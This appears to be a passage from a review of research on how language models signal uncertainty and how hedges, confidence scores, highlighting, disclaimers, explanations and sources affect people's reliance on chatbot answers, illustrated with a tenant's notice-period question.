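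In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate step, which the models had not been told about beforehand, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

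That gap alone proves little, because a model that withholds every answer below some level of confidence would produce it even if its confidence were a genuine estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore took the four models that do not reason before answering and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would keep or withhold its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). In Google's Gemma 4, internal activity just after the model answered predicted that later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. High stated confidence therefore mostly indicates that the model will keep its answer.

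In the same four models, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68). In reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons, probably because the probability of the final answer doesn't reflect doubts that arose during the reasoning. Earlier findings were also mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which stated confidence could beat token probabilities, and broader evaluations that found no way of asking models for their confidence that always worked best.

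### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If someone asks ten times and gets the same answer nine times, that agreement (called self-consistency) can serve as a confidence score of 90%. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement between a model's repeated answers is a sign that they are correct. The study used 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had collected, mostly by asking OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. On hard science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. Agreement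 was more useful with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it wrote out its reasoning. Its error rate was 42% overall but 28% when agreement was high. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence.

Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions but not for sentences, which can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the samples first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model or a similar tool to compare them. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the share of samples in group k is p_k, and the entropy is:

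H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose the tenant's question about notice gets ten replies, of which seven mean one month, two mean two months and one means three months. H is then 0.80, compared with 0 if all ten meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different. Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the spread of new answers to those questions.

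Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.69 for an entropy measure that did not account for meaning. The models were early ones such as LLaMA 2. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly indicated uncertainty.

A bigger problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake. If most of what it learned about tenancies concerns leases with one month's notice, all ten replies may say one month, and the entropy will be 0 even though her lease requires two. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors and warned that it does not catch consistent ones. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), its AUROC was only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested two small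 models on answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, where users most need a warning. Agreement among samples was barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. The spread of the model's own token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, and needs no extra samples.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer, which takes less computation than sampling several answers. The result is still an estimate of the model's uncertainty, which is low when the model makes the same mistake every time.

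### Agreement among different models

A second model might catch an error that the first one repeats, provided it does not make the same error. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both would accept 0.5% of them if their errors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured between models' outputs, both would accept 2.1%, about four times as many. Across 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

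Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In one analysis, which read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing which claims are true. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

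Adding more models does not remove the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Better models may not fail more independently, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate pairs agreed on their wrong answers more often.

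Disagreement is still a useful warning, because two models that contradict each other cannot both be right. Detecting it does not require a full second answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes a method in which a second model reads the first model's answer once and computes how improbable the words are.

### Conformal methods

The signals described so far score an answer but do not control how often answers above a given score are wrong. Conformal methods control this error rate by setting the cut-off score on a sample of questions whose answers people have checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied these methods to GPT-4 in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

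Suppose the sample has n = 99 questions. GPT-4 answers each one, splits its answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cut-off such that deleting all claims below it, or below any higher cut-off, leaves only correct claims. They sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest. For an error rate α of 10%, they take the cut-off at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which is the 90th. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off.

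The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the other 99. Its own safe cut-off is then equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling no higher than the 90th cut-off. When it does, the shortened answer is entirely correct. In the experiments, shortening the answers raised the share that were fully correct from 30% to 80% on one set of factual questions, from 78% to 93% on another and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

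The 90% is an average over all questions, so the system could be right 98% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones. An empty answer also counts as correct, so if the confidence scores are poor, the method still reaches 90% by deleting more true statements. The guarantee no longer holds if the new questions differ from the sample, for example if the cut-off was set on trivia and the new questions are about tenancy law. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which gives more weight to sample questions that resemble the new ones.

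### How training changes calibration

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated when an answer's score is the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Where 70% of the samples agreed, the common answer was right about 70% of the time. They argue that this calibration is a side effect of learning to predict text. If an answer given in 70% of samples were right only 60% of the time, the model could predict text better by making that answer less likely, and training would tend to make such an easy improvement. This argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

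Reinforcement learning for following instructions broke the good calibration of base models. Having the model reason step by step also broke it, because the answer then depends on reasoning the model has not yet done. Most people use chatbots that have had this training, and many of these chatbots also reason step by step, so the good calibration of base models is little help to most users.

Damani and colleagues studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for right answers. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on the questions that combine several passages. It got 63% of them right, with an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get exactly these scores. The ECE improved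 from the base model's 0.53, but only because the trained model got more answers right. On other kinds of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46.

To fix this, they subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. With a stated confidence of q, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. They proved that the model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. After this training, accuracy was almost the same at 62%, but the ECE fell to 0.03 and the AUROC rose to 0.69.

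In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that the two goals still conflict during training, and propose training for them separately. Their argument is consistent with the proof, which concerns the best possible result rather than the steps towards it. Damani and colleagues' model also did better than the base model on questions unlike those it had trained on, with an AUROC of 0.68, but its ECE on those questions was still 0.21.

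## Showing uncertainty and warnings to users

A confidence score can help the tenant only if she sees it, and its format affects what she has to do with it. The table shows how five formats might express doubt about her notice period.

| Format | What she might see | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but it seems to be one month" | Judge how much doubt the words express |
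| Number | "65% confident" | Weigh the chance of an error against the effort of checking |
| Highlighted words | "one month" marked in red | Check the marked part |
| Colour rating | An orange light beside the answer | Know what orange means and act on it |
| Standing disclaimer | "This chatbot can make mistakes" | Work out for herself which answers to check |

The first four can vary from one answer to the next, so they can help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. A standing disclaimer appears with every answer, so it can help only by changing how the user treats answers in general.

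### Hedged wording

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and influential test of hedges. In September 2023, the researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided. Participants could use any resources they liked, and most also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For two of the groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or from a general perspective ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

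| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the overall figures are not exact averages of the last two columns.)

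Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. People's accuracy improved on questions the AI got wrong and did not fall on those it got right, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. General hedges had smaller effects, which were not statistically significant.

Random hedges surprisingly helped, even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered agreement with right answers from 93% to 89% and with wrong ones from 56% to 48%. The hedge only made people more cautious, since d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.3 with or without it. But across all its answers the group had a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no hedges.

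Checking probably explains why the first-person group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People in this group said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones, and a search can expose errors that a hedge alone cannot. They also caught more errors in unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge, so the hedges may have made them warier of all the system's answers.

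First-person hedges would help less with a more accurate model. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer 86% of questions correctly with the hedges and 83% without. People with no AI did best in the experiment, but in this case they would do worst, at 77%. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Most of those who commented on the hedges thought the system was struggling with the question, but a few thought it was avoiding blame or trying to seem human.

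A chatbot's hedging is only a weak sign that its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone who rejected every hedged answer would avoid only about a quarter of the errors. As a signal of correctness, the hedges had an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Models also seldom hedged when a question left out something they needed to know, such as when the tenant doesn't mention her lease. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, but only 27 of 471 such answers stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information first. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites other research in which hedges did not track a model's certainty and did not always mean what people expected.

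### What readers think the model knows

Readers judge how reliable an answer is even when it contains no hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgments with the models' token probabilities. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 but tested older models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was right.

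In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' unedited explanations. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59 for the readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The readers' estimates were also further from the true accuracy than the models' probabilities were, which they call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

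The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and readers' confidence rose and fell accordingly. Their confidence also rose with length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave just the answer and the hedge. Yet readers were no better at judging the long explanations, with an average AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the briefest version. Long explanations may therefore cancel out some of the effect of a hedge.

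Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. From their existing data, they kept only the judgments in which the explanation happened to match, such as a "not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer or a "sure" one for a high-confidence answer. Both gaps were narrower in this subset. Readers were better at telling which answers were likely to be right, but on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

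The number of options helps explain why. Suppose a model gives its answer to a four-option question a 40% chance of being right and each of the other options a 20% chance. Someone who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Kim and colleagues' participants could make more use of their doubts, because they could search the web and because their questions were yes-or-no, so doubt about a "yes" was a reason to answer "no".

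### Numbers

A number lets people take the stakes into account in a way that a hedge does not. Let q be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one and C the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worth doing when:

(1 − q) × L > C

If a tenant could lose £1,000 in rent by relying on a wrong answer, an answer with a 90% chance of being right still has an expected loss of £100, so it is worth spending ten minutes checking the lease. For a film trivia question, the loss from a wrong answer is close to zero, so even a 60% chance of being right may be good enough.

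This calculation requires an accurate number, and few chatbots can reliably supply one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers not to present a model's stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless they have tested it for the task and setting where people will use it. The quality of the score seems to affect users' decisions. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) showed people different kinds of score, all under the same label, for explanations from models that answer questions about images. Worse calibration went with less accurate decisions and more over-reliance, and it accounted for about 60% of the variation in each. But the study compared only a few kinds of score, which also differed in other ways.

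Even well-calibrated confidence scores can fail to improve people's decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability without making their decisions more accurate. About three of every ten answers marked 70% are wrong, but the score doesn't show which three. To do better than accepting all ten, people need knowledge of their own or a way to check the answers.

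### Highlighted words and reasoning diagrams

A single confidence score for a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. A chatbot could assign high confidence to the claim that tenants have to give notice and low confidence to the length of notice. More detailed displays are meant to direct the reader to the doubtful part, and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether they do.

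They recruited 192 people in the United States through Prolific, nearly all with a degree and none in a medical job, and assigned 48 to each of four groups. Everyone answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could open the links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it. The text of the answers was the same for all groups, but the display of uncertainty differed:

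- The baseline group saw no uncertainty information.
- The output-level group saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- The relation-level group saw a diagram. It placed the main claim in one box and the arguments for and against it in others, each with its own score.
- The token-level group saw a red background behind individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. They could set a threshold to hide the weaker marks.

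| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 56% | 34% | 4.25 |
| Score bar | 66% | 62% | no significant drop | no significant drop | 4.09 |
| Diagram | 67% | 65% | 32% | 25% | 3.96 |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 65% | no significant drop | no significant drop | 4.16 |

Highlighting words in red made people agree with the AI more. Agreement with right answers rose from 83% to 89%, and agreement with wrong ones from 52% to 57%. (The paper also gives the second rise as 47% to 58%.) People became more accepting in general, and their answers were no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks offer "local reassurance". If only a few words are red, readers may think the rest of the answer has been approved. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding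 what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting had the opposite effect on logic questions, where people followed less of both the correct and the incorrect advice. Their participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, while Villavicencio and colleagues' participants saw it straight away and knew little about the subject. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. So could chance, since the rise in agreement that Villavicencio and colleagues found was only just significant. Neither experiment gives good reason to expect highlighted words to help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

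The score bar and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the AI less. The bar is the closest of the three to Kim and colleagues' hedges because it also expresses doubt about a whole answer. Both studies took their medical questions from the same collection, but the bar did not reduce agreement as first-person hedges had. People who saw the bar agreed with somewhat fewer of the AI's right answers and somewhat more of its wrong ones than the baseline group did, though these differences could be due to chance.

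The three groups differed in more than level of detail. The scores came from token probabilities in one group and from the model's own statements in the other two, and the displays were a bar, a diagram and coloured text. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method and display in practice, which is reasonable, but it means that the experiment compares three products more than three levels of detail. They also chose not to correct the scores for overall overconfidence, because current systems would show them uncorrected. Some participants noticed that the scores did not match the quality of the answers, and better scores might have had different effects.

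### How a signal can replace checking

The diagram's effect on checking may matter more than its effect on agreement. People who saw it opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it, and said more often that they had based their answers on the AI. People usually open links to check an answer, and a diagram that has already split the answer into arguments and graded each one can make checking seem unnecessary. One participant said they did not check because the AI had already summarised all the key information.

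But GPT-4o mini had also written the answers it graded. A source can expose mistakes that a model often repeats when it scores its own answers.

People with the diagram skipped web searches mainly when the AI's answer was right. On questions the AI got wrong, they searched about as often as the baseline group (32% and 33%). But they opened fewer links whether the answer was right or wrong. Their final answers were about as accurate as the baseline group's, perhaps because checking did not help much on such hard questions. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right.

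People who check fewer answers because of a signal can still find more errors if it flags enough of them. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a reader with no signal checks half of them at random. If a check always exposes an error, she finds about ten. With a signal that flags 25 answers, she checks only those. If they include 12 of the errors, she finds more errors with half as many checks. If they include only six, the signal is still slightly better than chance, but she misses 14 errors instead of ten. Checking only flagged answers reduces missed errors only if the signal flags a larger share of the errors than the share of answers she would have checked without it.

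The same signal can therefore also help one reader and harm another. The tenant who never checks anything can only benefit from a flag that prompts her to read her lease, but a careful solicitor who would have read it anyway is worse off if a high score persuades her not to.

### Colour ratings

Showing a score as a traffic light comes close to giving users an instruction. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a traffic light with 72 doctors trained in using AI. A 2025 trial with 44 such doctors, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had found that flawed advice lowered their diagnostic scores by 14.0 percentage points, so training alone had not protected them.

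In the 2026 trial, each doctor worked through six vignettes, which are short written cases with a patient's history, examination findings and first test results. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious clinical errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning against a rubric covering the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

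The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to remind doctors that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average decided the colour of the light. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that all three models were 100% confident. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, an average of 88% would turn the light red, though doctors might well read red as "probably wrong". One of the three raters was also the model that gave the advice, so the rating was not fully independent.

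Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is some of the better evidence for a reliability signal, because the trial was randomised and used professionals, a recent model and realistic cases. But the interval is wide, so the true gain could be anywhere from barely noticeable to about as large as the harm in the earlier trial.

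The trial cannot show which cue helped, because every doctor in the treatment group saw both. The test accuracy was the same for every case, so on its own it could only make doctors more or less cautious in general, whereas the light varied between cases and could also help them tell correct AI answers from wrong ones. A trial with four groups, shown neither cue, each cue alone, or both, could separate the two effects.

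The trial's abstract also gives a single result for all six vignettes, not separate results for correct and flawed advice. An average gain of 7.6 points could mean that doctors did 15.2 points better with flawed advice and no worse with correct advice, or that they did 20.2 points better with flawed advice and 5 points worse with correct advice. If only one recommendation in ten were flawed, doctors would gain about 1.5 points on average in the first case and lose about 2.5 in the second. The result therefore does not show whether the cues would help doctors whose AI is usually right.

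Testing with planted errors may also overstate how well the light would work in a hospital. The three models would probably give higher ratings to errors they tend to make, and the light would then reassure doctors when they most needed a warning.

### Standing disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a permanent notice. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, quotes the best-known one, "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and finds that current models' confidence in their answers exceeds their accuracy. The notice applies to every answer, so it does not help users choose which ones to doubt. It could still reduce over-reliance by prompting people to check, as Kim and colleagues' random hedges seem to have done. A disclaimer had the best results of the three safeguards in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but participants saw it only a few times.

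Such an effect could fade through habituation, as people stop noticing a warning they see every day. There is little direct evidence that this happens with chatbot disclaimers, though researchers often assume it does.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages on medicine, finance and AI, with a disclaimer in small print, in bold, in a banner at the top or not at all. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for small print, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, differences that were not statistically significant. They rated it at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, which suggests the question did not measure influence well.

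Todkar takes the banner's weak effect as a sign that people have learned to ignore such notices. However, the study did not track responses over time, and its passages on AI were general information about AI systems, not a chatbot's answers. A better test would show people the same notice for several weeks and measure how their handling of right and wrong answers changed. The disclaimer may also have backfired for one participant, who commented that it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in what it said.

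Chatbots can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself, such as a statement that they are not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is uncertain because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

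The decline was also uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for medical images fell to 1.05% in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

More recent models vary just as much. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. In 11% of the answers, the model said that it was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models gave this disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%. When the user was a patient, the rate was 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2% for Claude Fable 5 and 40% for Grok 4.6. The researchers used the developers' programming interfaces, so they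 did not count any notices that the apps display around an answer.

The two audits used different questions, so their results cannot be combined into one trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions, but in at most 24% of its answers for any group of users in Flathers and colleagues' audit.

Chatbots that omit disclaimers may still urge caution. In Flathers and colleagues' audit, 85% of answers recommended seeing a professional, which Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer. The models gave this advice more often to patients and their caregivers (95% of answers) than to clinicians (66%). Because patients see it in nearly every answer, it gives them little help in telling a risky answer from a safe one.

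Models have also not concentrated disclaimers where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all the years that Sharma and colleagues studied, models included disclaimers in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about drug safety and interactions. The researchers recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimers is more useful than adding one to every answer, because a stronger warning about a drug interaction can stand out only if other answers do not carry the same warning.

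## Sources, citations and explanations

An explanation or a source might make an answer easier for the tenant to check, whereas a disclaimer can only remind her to check it. The chatbot could give reasons for its answer that one month's notice is enough, or link to official guidance that she can read.

A chatbot's explanation gives reasons to believe its answer, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

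### The cost of checking

By 2022, several experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some had found that they increased it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to rely on AI, contrary to a common view that they defer to it because of mental habits they can hardly avoid. Someone who sees an AI's answer can do the task herself, check the answer or accept it. Accepting takes the least effort, so she will use an explanation only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. They thought earlier experiments had mostly tested explanations that didn't make checking much easier. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

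The earlier rule, which compares the cost of a check with the expected loss from a wrong answer, (1 − q) × L, leads to the same prediction. If checking costs C₀ without an explanation and C₁ with one, the explanation changes what a person does only when:

C₁ < (1 − q) × L < C₀

People check answers to easy tasks even without an explanation, because checking takes little effort. If an explanation is hard to follow, checking still takes a lot of effort, and people accept the answer with or without the explanation.

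Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The drawn path reduced over-reliance on large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference on small (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. A written list of moves ("left, up, right…") was no better than no explanation, probably because it took a lot of effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

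People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the expected loss from accepting its answer is ten cents at the higher reward and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

The drawn path made people more cautious, and an exploratory analysis found that it also made their answers on large mazes more accurate. But whenever the AI was wrong, the path contained visible proof of the mistake. A language model's explanation may not. If the chatbot tells the tenant that she has a rolling tenancy and that rolling tenancies need one month's notice, each step sounds reasonable, and only her lease shows that the conclusion is wrong.

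### Explanations written by language models

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources together in August 2024. They asked 308 people eight trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got these questions right. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

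The last two columns of the table show how many questions people would get right if the chatbot were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time, assuming people behaved the same way in both cases.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct, AI 50% right | Correct, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
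| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People who saw only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. In signal detection terms, sources raised d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, from −0.33 to 0.15. They barely changed c, which measures how cautious people are about agreeing (−0.61 to −0.55). Explanations mainly made people less cautious, lowering c from −0.61 to −0.86.

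Even so, chatbots should not necessarily stop explaining their answers. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time, people would do best with both an explanation and sources, and slightly better with an explanation alone than with sources alone. The explanations for wrong answers may also have been unusually persuasive, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer, right or wrong, though they report that these explanations resembled what it wrote when they simply asked the question.

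Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

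Explanations helped even less with visual puzzles. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 master's students to solve puzzles by choosing the picture missing from a grid. The students answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected another model's answer.

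| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident, with no further gain in accuracy. The study was small, and students who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to think again, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation.

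Explanations helped a great deal in another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six of which were right. Students who also saw ChatGPT's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers and 55.5% for those who saw its answers with a human expert's explanations. They also did better than ChatGPT's own 60%, and people working with AI seldom outperform the AI alone. They followed its right answers more often and corrected more of its wrong ones. However, each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same statistical test result for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two may be a mistake.

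### An experiment with radiologists

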